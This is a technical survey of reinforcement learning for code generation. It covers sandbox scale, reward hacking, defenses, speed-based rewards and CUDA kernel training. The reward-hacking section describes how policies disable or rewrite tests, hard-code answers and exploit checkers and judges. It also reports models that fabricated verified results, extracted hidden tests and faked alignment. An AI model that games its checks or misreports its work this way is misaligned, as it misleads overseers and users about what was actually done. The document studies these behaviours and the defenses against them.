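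Repository sandboxes also spend most of their time (74% to 91% in traces from Amazon) waiting for the model's next command. A machine can therefore host many more sandboxes than it has cores. One unit of DeepSeek's platform has about 160 machines with 30,000 cores in total, and has run about 380,000 sandboxes at once, or 13 per core. Memory is harder to share, because a sandbox keeps its files and processes while it waits. At that peak, the unit's 250 TB of memory is about 660 MB per sandbox.

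Some developers have disclosed the scale of their systems, including the team behind Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Dev* (2025):

| Developer | Disclosed scale | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 380,000 at once and 3 million a day in one unit | Containers, microVMs and full virtual machines |
| Amazon | 11,858 at once; 3.1 million in two weeks | Containers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 10,000 at once; more than 25,000 images | Containers |
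| Tencent | Millions a day | gVisor |

The developers reported these figures themselves, and the sandboxes differ in size. At Amazon's peak, each sandbox had a tenth of a core and a 43 MB image, whereas Amazon's repository tasks normally reserved two cores and 8 GiB of memory. Creating many sandboxes at once is a separate problem. When Amazon tested 10,000 simultaneous requests, half of the sandboxes were ready after 116 seconds and all after 308 seconds.

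Faster sandboxes do not necessarily make training much faster. In the runs that Yan and colleagues traced, waiting for a rollout's sandbox took at most 0.9% of a training step's time, while running the tests took 8% to 11% with one test suite and 38% with two. Keeping sandboxes ready cut the wait before grading from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 but reserved 2.46 times as many processor-hours. Three pairs of training runs did not establish that it shortened training steps after the first. In three of Amazon's four sets of runs, the sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs, so even a large saving on sandboxes would barely lower the total cost of training.

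## Programs that earn the reward without solving the task

If the tests for the largest-number problem include no all-negative list, they accept program B. This is an accidental false positive, because the program is a genuine attempt and the tests miss its mistake. In test gaming, which most papers call reward hacking, the policy has learned a behavior that triggers acceptance whether or not the task is done, such as writing a program that stores the answers to known tests.

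Definitions of reward hacking differ in breadth. An anti-hacking policy printed in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) covers any approach that gets a passing score without a correct, general solution, which would include even program B. METR (2026) uses a narrower definition that covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies the task disallows.

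The difference between gaming the tests and passing them with a flawed program matters in training because a trick that works on many problems can spread. Each update that reinforces it on one problem may make it more likely on the others. The false positives in Zhang's MBPP runs, by contrast, were varied mistakes, and their share of the rewarded programs barely grew.

Some programs earn the reward by exploiting weak tests, for example by hard-coding known answers. Others alter or bypass the test procedure by editing the tests, replacing the problem with an easier one, or finding where the expected answer is stored. Adding more tests can catch a program fitted to known cases, but not one that disables the tests.

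### When an exploit takes over

An exploit can spread only if the policy sometimes produces it and it earns more than the average program in its group. If a policy games the tests in 1% of its rollouts, a group of sixteen has a 15% chance of containing at least one program that does so. If the other fifteen programs fail, that program gets an advantage of +3.87. If twelve of the others are correct, it gets only +0.48, the same as each correct program.

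Gaming should therefore spread fastest on problems the policy cannot solve. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write GPU code, reports frequent gaming by a 7-billion-parameter model. Its explanation is that when the model could not write a correct program, gamed programs were probably the only ones that earned a positive reward.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested which exploits do the most damage. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with four rollouts per problem, and built specific faults into the checker. The table shows pass@1 on new problems, judged by a perfect checker. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

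| Fault in the checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

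The two trigger words had very different effects because each came with a different kind of answer. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic. They stopped improving once nearly every answer passed, but kept what they had learned. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something like a Python program and made up its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that was nearly always wrong.

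Egashira and colleagues use a trigger's conditional advantage to measure this association. They score the answers with a perfect checker, compute each answer's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger. The result is positive if answers with the trigger tend to score above their group's average. It does not measure how much extra reward the exploit earns from the faulty checker.

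They then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the results were:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

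Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its prompt. Rare phrases with a negative advantage usually disappeared as the model learned to solve the problems, and phrases with a positive advantage led to a plateau.

In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the damage follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the same two factors but do not multiply them, and the examples do not fit a product. Ignoring the sign, the product is about twice as large for "to the result" as for "reason step by", but the damage was far smaller.

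The checker's initial error rate was also a poor predictor of how well the models ended up. Halving the range of accepted wrong numbers, so that it lay entirely above or below the true answer, reduced the checker's errors at the start but made the final models worse. The exploit did less damage when it was less reliable. If "python" triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models learned almost normally.

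Egashira and colleagues leave code to future work. No ordinary unit test rewards a single word, so the thresholds from their experiments don't apply to code, but their reasoning probably does. A program that replaces its tests or hard-codes answers is seldom a correct solution, so most code exploits should have a negative conditional advantage, as the word "python" did in their experiments. These exploits should be most dangerous when the policy already produces them fairly often. How often it does so depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it.

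A policy's initial acceptance rate and share of gamed answers may not fully determine its outcome. In a theoretical model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), policies that started with the same values for both had different outcomes, depending on the features of the answers that the verifier rejected.

### Policies that can overwrite their tests

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The solution went in one file and the test was in another, and the model could edit both. Models were rewarded for passing the test and following a basic format, but the researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle.

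Two of the eight models trained with GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to game the test. The other six improved at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% (about 190) in which o4-mini had cheated.

Gupta and Joshi count two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, as having learned to game the test. Both reached a rate of 80% to 90% of rollouts during training. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B gamed the test in fewer than 20% of rollouts, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did. Each model has only one training curve, so the count could change with repeated runs.

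The concentration of gamed solutions in the training data had more effect than their number. When 100 of the 2,000 solutions in a smaller set (5%) were gamed, Llama-3.2-3B eventually gamed the test about 80% of the time. The larger set had about 190 gamed solutions, but at a lower concentration.

The examples also influenced which exploit each model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

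Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used medium and hard LeetCode problems and let the policy replace the function that ran the tests. They never suggested that it do so. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The main experiment used Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the same pattern held across five random seeds for each:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained checks that the policy's own programs failed.
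2. Until about step 25, the policy mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. It then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing, and this soon dominated training.

The exploit was common from the start but spread only once it earned a reward. Too little reward from correct programs also contributed. Phi-4-mini kept solving easy and medium problems and never returned to gaming the reward on them, while the weaker Llama model did. Both models returned to gaming sooner when fewer correct programs were allowed to contribute to each update.

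This may explain why gaming was much more common here than in *Countdown-Code* without the fine-tuning, where most models could earn the reward by solving the task. Model families also differ, but not in the same way across studies. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which covers about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to game tests very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for exploits. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, however, the models that gamed most were all Qwen models.

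Gaming can spread to tasks where the original exploit is impossible. After training on the puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues gave three models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be gaming rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These programs hard-coded answers instead of disabling tests, which suggests the models had learned more than one specific trick. The judge was another language model, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

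### What developers and evaluators have disclosed

A 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, linked gaming coding tasks to misbehavior in unrelated settings. As Khalifa and colleagues summarize it, Claude models that had learned to game these tasks went on to fake agreement with their training goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether the gaming they induced in small models has similar effects.

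In its technical report on its agents' 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. OpenAI also writes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without any special prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of reasoning about grading or monitoring varied widely during GPT-5.6 Sol's training but trended slightly upward overall. A programmer may also think about the tests while writing a correct solution, so such reasoning is not in itself reward hacking.

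The card reports that the finished model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results during internal use. In one case, it wrote in a draft that it had computed and verified an equation, when its script had been given the known answer. OpenAI says that such behavior is rare in absolute terms and suspects that it stems partly from the model's greater persistence.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that cheating can distort a measurement. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

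METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

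METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The evaluation also cannot show whether training caused the cheating, and METR notes that prompts and task wording affect how often it occurs.

### Defenses

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Wu and Tang's experiment is one of the few that compare several defenses under the same conditions. In the table, the gaming rate comes from test problems on which the model could overwrite the tests, while the share solved comes from separate runs in which it could not.

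| Condition during training | Phi-4-mini: gamed | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: gamed | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests protected | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Tests writable, no defense | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Writable, penalty from a second model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Writable, penalty based on internal activity | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

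Keeping the tests out of the program's reach worked best, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that it is generally simpler than their own method. But Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct left Khalifa and colleagues' test file alone and instead changed the target in the file it was supposed to edit, so a verifier should use its own copies of both the problem and the tests. Even then, a program can exploit weak tests or find answers elsewhere in the environment.

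Hiding the tests makes it harder for a policy to hard-code their answers, as Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' policies learned to do when public tests earned credit. It does not prevent tampering, and gaming still became the dominant behavior in Wu and Tang's work, where the prompts did not include the tests. METR's evaluation shows that repeated submissions can reveal information about hidden tests.

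Fresh tests run after training can expose gaming that the training reward missed, but by then the model has already learned to game. How much they reveal also depends on the problems chosen. Phi-4-mini trained without a defense scored 14 points lower on protected LeetCode tests than when trained with protected tests, but only 4 points lower on MBPP (48.2% vs. 52.4%). A trainer who checked only MBPP could easily have missed that the model gamed nearly every LeetCode problem. Failing a fresh test does not prove gaming, since an ordinary bug can also cause a failure.

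Training can also include trusted checks. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker every tenth step meant that runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using the checker every second step, and even then the policy still produced the trigger.

In Wu and Tang's experiment, a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, looked for attempts to exploit the evaluator, and the trainer penalized the rollouts it flagged. This reduced gaming by more than two-thirds, but the exploit involved, rewriting a test function, is relatively easy to recognize. Subtler exploits are harder to detect. In a study of synthetic coding exploits that Gupta and Joshi cite, a detector's average F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten attempts at once, but the scores for exploits classed as semantic stayed between 0 and 0.4.

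Agents can also learn to exploit a language model that judges their outputs. *Gaia2* (2026) describes training an agent with a verifier that included such a judge. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code in its outputs, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this exploit in later runs.

Khalifa and colleagues lowered the reward for a gamed pass from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each penalty brought gaming below 20% while performance on the real puzzle kept improving. Larger penalties worked better and also reduced gaming on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Detection was unusually easy because every exploit in this environment required changing a file, which can be caught by comparing files. That comparison would not catch answers hard-coded in the file the model is meant to write.

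GRPO can also cancel a partial penalty. If one program in a group of sixteen games the tests and the rest fail, its advantage is +3.87 whether its reward is 1 or 0.25, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The penalty affects the direction of training only when the group also contains a program that solves the task, so it may do little on problems the policy cannot solve. Giving the gaming program a reward of 0 avoids this.

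Wu and Tang's own method penalizes a pattern in the model's internal activity, which they found by comparing the model's responses to paired sentences about taking shortcuts and doing a task properly. The penalty cut gaming by about three-quarters or more in both main models, and in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. According to the paper, however, each rollout's score comes from the last token of the prompt. That token should be identical for every rollout in a group, so the score could not distinguish between them. The description is probably incomplete or wrong, which makes the method hard to reproduce.

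Khalifa and colleagues tested two wordings of an instruction not to modify the tests. Both brought gaming below 20%, but they also hurt performance on the puzzle, which fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder one. They also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model to use the exploit during training and removes that instruction afterwards. This nearly eliminated gaming at test time, though performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.

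Removing o4-mini's gamed solutions before fine-tuning gave the best result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gaming then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The filter has to check whether each solution is correct, because all the gamed ones had passed the test. Filtering also cannot help with models such as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered an exploit without any examples.

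## How a measured runtime becomes a reward

A program can pass every test and still be slower than it needs to be. For the largest-number problem, a program that sorts the whole list and prints the last number gets the same reward as program A, which scans the list once, if both finish within the time limit. A trainer who wants faster code has to make the reward depend on runtime. The usual measure is speedup, the runtime of a baseline program divided by the runtime of the new program on the same work. If the baseline takes 2 seconds and the new program takes 1.25 seconds, the speedup is 1.6.

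Speedup is harder to use as a reward than a test verdict. A verdict can't exceed 1, but for most problems nobody knows the fastest possible program, so speedup has no natural maximum. Speedup also depends on the choice of baseline and varies slightly between runs of the same program.

Rewarding speed can separate programs that all pass the tests and would otherwise earn the same reward, which gives no training signal. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* that rewarding speed reduced the share of skipped batches by a tenth for a strong 32-billion-parameter model. For a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 25% to about 32% because fewer programs met the stricter standard.

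### Why speed cannot make up for a wrong answer

The reward must count speed only if the program passes every test. Otherwise, a program that prints 0 and stops would beat any program that reads its input. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded speed alone, the trained policy solved none of the test problems.

Adding a speed score to a correctness score is risky for the same reason. In *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025), the policy receives a Python program with its measured performance and tries to improve it. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for format, correctness and efficiency. When the goal is a shorter runtime, the efficiency score is

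$$\tanh\left(\frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}{t_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

which is 0.76 for a program that finishes almost instantly and −0.76 for one that takes twice as long as the original. For the same prompt, the correctness score is always 1.5 higher for a right program than for a wrong one. With equal weights, a wrong program that stops at once would therefore narrowly outscore a right one that takes twice as long, by 1.52 to 1.50, if the trainer times wrong programs like any others.

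Chambon and colleagues compared an additive reward with a gated one. With their 7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct programs was 46.2% under the gated reward and 35.8% under the additive one. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the drop was only from 70.2% to 68.3%, perhaps because that model wrote fewer wrong programs to begin with.

### Taking the measurement

Small inputs hide differences in speed. Suppose that starting Python takes 0.02 seconds and two programs then need 0.001 and 0.002 seconds of work. The measured speedup is 1.05, although one program does its work twice as fast. With a thousand times as much work, the measured speedup is 1.98. Chambon and colleagues found that the original CodeContests tests ran for 0.088 seconds on average, so timing noise of a few hundredths of a second could determine which program looked faster. They generated larger inputs and kept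 the 1,302 of 2,723 problems on which human solutions differed enough in runtime.

The first runs of a program are often slower because its data is not yet in the processor's fast memory. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) discards three warm-up runs and averages the next ten. One unusually slow run affects a median less than an average. If five runs take 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.60 seconds, the average is 1.12 seconds and the median is 1.01.

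Repetition helps little if other work slows every run, so the program also needs the machine to itself. Chambon and colleagues first timed programs on the same machines that ran the training. Rerunning unchanged code there moved its rank among human solutions by 41 percentage points on average. They also cite PIE, a project on speeding up C++ programs, which found that identical code could appear 1.91 times as fast as itself. They switched to a separate cluster that isolates each run and used a ranking method chosen for its stability, after which scores moved by about 3 points. Conditions on the cluster still drifted, so they corrected for it using the runtimes of known human programs and discarded rollouts more than 30 training steps old.

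A small measurement error can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true runtimes of two correct rollouts are 1.00 and 1.03 seconds, and the baseline takes 2 seconds. The speedups are 2.00 and 1.94. If the first program's runtime is measured 5% too high, at 1.05 seconds, its speedup drops to 1.90 and the slower program looks faster. In a group of these two, GRPO gives the faster program an advantage of +1 and the slower one −1, and the error swaps them. As with pass rates, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a tiny difference, so Chambon and colleagues only subtract the group's average.

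If two programs' true runtimes differ by 3% and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5%, comparing one run of each program ranks them wrongly 34% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each reduces this to 9%.

The effect of the baseline's speed depends on how the reward is defined. If the reward is the speedup, with 0 for wrong programs, a baseline that is twice as slow doubles every reward in the group, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the change. If the reward depends on beating the baseline, programs can earn it easily when the baseline is slow but may be unable to earn it when the baseline is fast.

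### Four reward shapes

The next table shows the rewards that four methods give to one wrong program and four correct ones, with GRPO's advantage in brackets. The ratio column uses the speedup itself as the reward. The logarithm column uses the limits from *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026), and assumes that the wrong program fails every test. The threshold column uses the levels from *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which are −1 for a wrong program, 1 for a correct one, 2 for beating one baseline by more than 5% and 3 for also beating a second. In this table, the second baseline is 1.6 times as fast as the first.

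| Program | Ratio | Logarithm, clipped | Thresholds | Rank in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 (−0.61) | −2 (−1.25) | −1 (−1.66) | 0 (−1.41) |
| Speedup 0.8 | 0.8 (−0.50) | −0.32 (−0.40) | 1 (−0.15) | 1 (−0.71) |
| Speedup 1.04 | 1.04 (−0.47) | 0.06 (−0.21) | 1 (−0.15) | 2 (0) |
| Speedup 1.5 | 1.5 (−0.41) | 0.58 (+0.06) | 2 (+0.60) | 3 (+0.71) |
| Speedup 20 | 20 (+2.00) | 4 (+1.80) | 3 (+1.36) | 4 (+1.41) |

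When the reward is the raw speedup ratio, only the program with the extreme value gets a positive advantage, and a correct program with a 1.5-fold speedup is treated little better than a wrong one. This does more harm if the extreme value, 20, is a measurement error.

The logarithm reduces this effect and treats a doubling and a halving of speed as equal and opposite. With thresholds, noise changes the reward only near a boundary, but an improvement that does not cross a boundary earns nothing extra. Ranking programs within the group removes the effect of outliers, but the gap between speedups of 1.00 and 1.01 counts as much as the gap between 1.5 and 20. The best program gets the top rank even if every program in the group is slower than the baseline.

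Chambon and colleagues avoid that last problem by ranking programs against a fixed set of human solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 10,000 steps with different rewards and tested it on 302 problems:

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness only, with added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
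| Correctness gate, then average runtime | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Correctness gate, then exact rank among humans | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| 1 if correct and within 0.5 seconds on large tests | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |
| 1 if correct and in the fastest 30% of humans | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

(The binary rewards give −1 otherwise.)

Using the logarithm of the average runtime made almost no difference. The binary rewards did best, and Chambon and colleagues suggest that coarse levels filter out timing noise. Another likely reason is that the exact-rank reward gives even slow correct programs a large advantage over wrong ones, which leaves less incentive to be fast. Their results support this explanation, because reserving more of the reward for correctness made the trained policy's programs slower.

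Based on repeated runs, differences of more than about 2 points in the middle column are unlikely to come from chance in training. The binary rewards lead the exact rank by well over 2 points, but the human ranking's lead over a simple half-second limit is not that large. The limit has to suit the tests, since raising it from half a second to 2 seconds reduced the middle-column figure from 29.4% to 22.1%.

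### CUDA Agent

Dai and colleagues trained a model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on NVIDIA GPUs. Their baselines are two ways of running the same calculation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Eager mode runs one operation at a time, while torch.compile optimizes the calculation automatically.

A language model created 6,000 training tasks by combining up to five operations at a time from PyTorch and a related library. Tasks were kept only if they took between 1 and 100 milliseconds in eager mode. The policy is an agent that can compile, test and time its code over up to 150 turns. Timing takes place on a separate pool of 128 GPUs, each reserved for one job at a time.

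The first attempt at reinforcement learning collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of CUDA code in the model's earlier training, which led the policy to sample many tokens with tiny probabilities. Small rounding differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it then made GRPO-style probability ratios, which PPO also uses, fluctuate wildly. They solved the problem in stages:

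1. They trained the model with PPO to write a kernel in a single answer.
2. They let this model work as an agent, kept its successful attempts, and fine-tuned it on them.
3. They trained the critic to predict the rewards of the recorded attempts.
4. They ran PPO on the full agent task for 150 steps.

The results are for the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programming. The last column is a geometric mean over correct programs.

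| Model | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, before training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46 |
| Trained on raw speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Trained on the staged reward | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The staged reward stops increasing once a kernel is more than 5% faster than both baselines, yet it led to a larger average speedup than rewarding raw speedup without a limit. Dai and colleagues explain that raw speedup favors easy kernels, where large speedups are possible. PPO does not rescale rewards for each problem as GRPO does, so those kernels can dominate the updates. The evaluation also takes the fastest correct kernel from up to 200 turns, which helps the agent exceed the 5% margin.

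The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward's shape, because the raw reward used only torch.compile as a baseline and the staged reward used both baselines. Each reward also appears to have been tested in only one run. But the gap is large, and it is in the same direction as in Chambon and colleagues' results on ordinary Python code.

### Adding a score for the code's structure

Mahmud and colleagues also train a model to write CUDA, starting from sequential C programs or PyTorch code. Their reward for execution, where $p$ is the share of tests passed and $S$ is the speedup, is

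$$R = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if the program does not compile} \\ -2(1-p) & \text{if it fails any test} \\ \text{clip}(\log_2 S,\ -0.5,\ 4) - 0.5\,\text{cv} & \text{if it passes every test} \end{cases}$$

The upper limit of 4 corresponds to a 16-fold speedup, since $2^4 = 16$. The last term penalizes unstable runtimes; cv is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The formula uses the median of five runs, although the paper's description of the testing software mentions an average.

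Under this gate, the policy could still learn to prefer an incorrect program to a correct but slow one. A program that passes four of five tests gets −0.4, while a correct program that takes at least 1.41 times as long as the baseline gets −0.5 or less.

A second reward scores the code without running it. Software extracts features such as how regularly the program reads memory, how many calculations it does per memory access and how often its threads must wait for one another. A small neural network converts these features into a score, which the trainer adds to the execution reward. The network was trained on pairs of fast and slow programs for the same task. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the geometric mean speedup, with five attempts per task.

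| Reward | New C tasks | BabelTower (C tasks) | KernelBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-32B before training) | 72%, 6.2× | 86%, 4.92× | 56%, 0.53× |
| Structure only | 75%, 6.9× | 81%, 4.6× | 76%, 3.7× |
| Execution only | 81%, 9.3× | 87%, 6.1× | 84%, 4.3× |
| Both | 89%, 11.02× | 94%, 9.02× | 93%, 6.41× |

The combination did best on all three benchmarks, but Mahmud and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. The structural score may help most when programs earn the same execution reward. Many probably do on the new C tasks, where the average speedup is 11-fold and speedups above 16-fold earn no extra reward.

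Mahmud and colleagues report that their system also beats CUDA Agent on KernelBench, 6.41× to 3.09×. But they measured CUDA Agent at 86% correct, whereas Dai and colleagues reported 98.8%, so the two evaluations must differ in some important way.

### Runtime rewards for ordinary processors

Researchers used reinforcement learning to generate fast code before they did so with language models. AlphaDev, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, built short sorting routines one assembly instruction at a time and received rewards for correctness and speed. Some of its routines became part of a standard C++ library.

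SuperCoder applies the idea to longer assembly programs, averaging 130 lines. The policy receives a C program and the assembly that the GCC compiler produces from it at its highest standard optimization level, and is trained to write faster assembly. The reward is 0 if any test fails and otherwise the raw speedup over GCC's version. Training on 7,872 programs raised the share of correct outputs on 200 other programs from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup from 1.10x to 1.46x.

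Wei and colleagues count a wrong or slower program as a speedup of 1, since a user could fall back on GCC's version. Some of the increase therefore comes from writing more correct programs. Averaged over correct programs only, the speedup rose from about 1.16 to 1.48, so the code itself also became faster. A reward with partial credit for passing some tests gave 1.38. The other reward gave 1.46, with a 95% interval of ±0.12, so the two may be equally good. The raw speedup ratio may work better as a reward here than for GPU code because speedups over GCC are modest. Three-quarters of the trained model's speedups were below about 1.64, so large outliers are less likely.

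*Afterburner* ranks each program against an average of about 107 human solutions per problem. Over repeated rounds of revision, the model trained with GRPO raised its pass@1 from 47% to 62% and its score for beating human solutions on combined time and memory from 31% to 45%. Models trained on fixed examples stopped improving after a few rounds. However, Chambon and colleagues point out that the share of solutions slower than every human reference rose from 0.33% to 7.33%.

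A speed reward also encourages the policy to remove anything the tests do not require. When Wei and colleagues examined assembly code that Claude Opus 4 had sped up, they found that the model had repeatedly removed stack canaries, which detect some kinds of memory corruption. Ordinary tests do not try to corrupt memory, so a program without this protection still passes. Chambon and colleagues' policies similarly dropped class wrappers that other software might need to call the code.

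Much of the speed in Chambon and colleagues' experiment came from simple changes. They compared the fastest programs from a 32-billion-parameter model trained for speed with the fastest from the same model trained only for correctness, and had another language model classify the differences. The speed-trained model's program was faster because of quicker input and output in 47% of the pairs that could be classified, and because of small savings such as tighter loops in 34%. In 13%, it used an algorithm whose runtime grows more slowly with input size. The fastest human solutions had this algorithmic advantage in 22% of their comparisons with the correctness-trained model.

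## Training models to write fast GPU kernels

CUDA Agent writes GPU kernels, which are programs that process thousands of pieces of data at once. Kernels do most of the calculation in AI systems, so a faster one can lower the cost of every model that uses it. Writing kernels suits execution-based rewards because the existing PyTorch code supplies both the correct output and a runtime to beat.

Fast kernels are hard to write because moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of GELU, a function that neural networks apply to every number in a large array. PyTorch's eager mode computes it in seven steps, each with its own kernel that reads the array from the GPU's main memory and writes the result back. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a single kernel that ran 8.5 times as fast by reading each number once, doing all seven steps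 and writing the answer. This technique, called fusion, helps much less when a large matrix multiplication takes most of the time.

A programmer also has to fit a kernel to a particular GPU and input size. Language models have seen few examples of kernels. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that CUDA made up only 0.073% of a widely used collection of public code.

### The KernelBench task

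Each of KernelBench's 250 tasks has a PyTorch program and code that generates inputs of a fixed size. The model writes a replacement and may choose which operations to rewrite. The verifier runs both programs on five random inputs, checks that their outputs agree within a tolerance, and times both over repeated runs.

Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. The main measure is the share of the $N$ tasks with a kernel that is both correct and more than $p$ times as fast as PyTorch:

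$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}_i \text{ and speedup}_i > p)$$

If a model writes one wrong kernel and three correct ones with speedups of 0.8, 1.1 and 3, its fast₀ is 75%, its fast₁ is 50% and its fast₂ is 25%. In early 2025, with one attempt per task, DeepSeek-R1 had a fast₁ of 12% on Level 1, 36% on Level 2 and 2% on Level 3.

### Four training systems

The four systems below use different baselines, test tasks and numbers of attempts, so their results do not form a ranking.

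| System | Reward for a correct kernel | Attempts per rollout in training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 0.3 + speedup | 4 | Average speedup of 1.10 over PyTorch, best of 128 attempts |
| CUDA-L1 | Speedup, normalized and clipped | 1 | Mean speedup of 3.12 over PyTorch, median 1.42 |
| Dr. Kernel (14B) | 1 + speedup (up to 3) + share of GPU time | 3 | 25.6% of Level 2 kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch |
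| GPT-5 for kernels | Rises with speedup from 0.31 toward 1 | 1 | 21.8% of tasks faster than torch.compile |

*Kevin* starts from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and trains it on 180 KernelBench tasks. The policy writes four kernels in a row and sees the test results and runtime of each before writing the next. A wrong kernel scores 0. Each kernel's reward is its own score $r_t$ plus a discounted share of the scores that follow:

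$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{4} 0.4^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

If four attempts score 0, 0.8, 2.3 and 0, their rewards are 0.69, 1.72, 2.30 and 0. The first attempt failed but still gets a reward because better kernels followed it.

This scheme also favors earlier attempts. If all four attempts scored 1, their rewards would be 1.62, 1.56, 1.40 and 1. The trainer normalizes rewards over all 64 kernels for a task, so the first attempt would get a higher advantage than an equally good fourth one.

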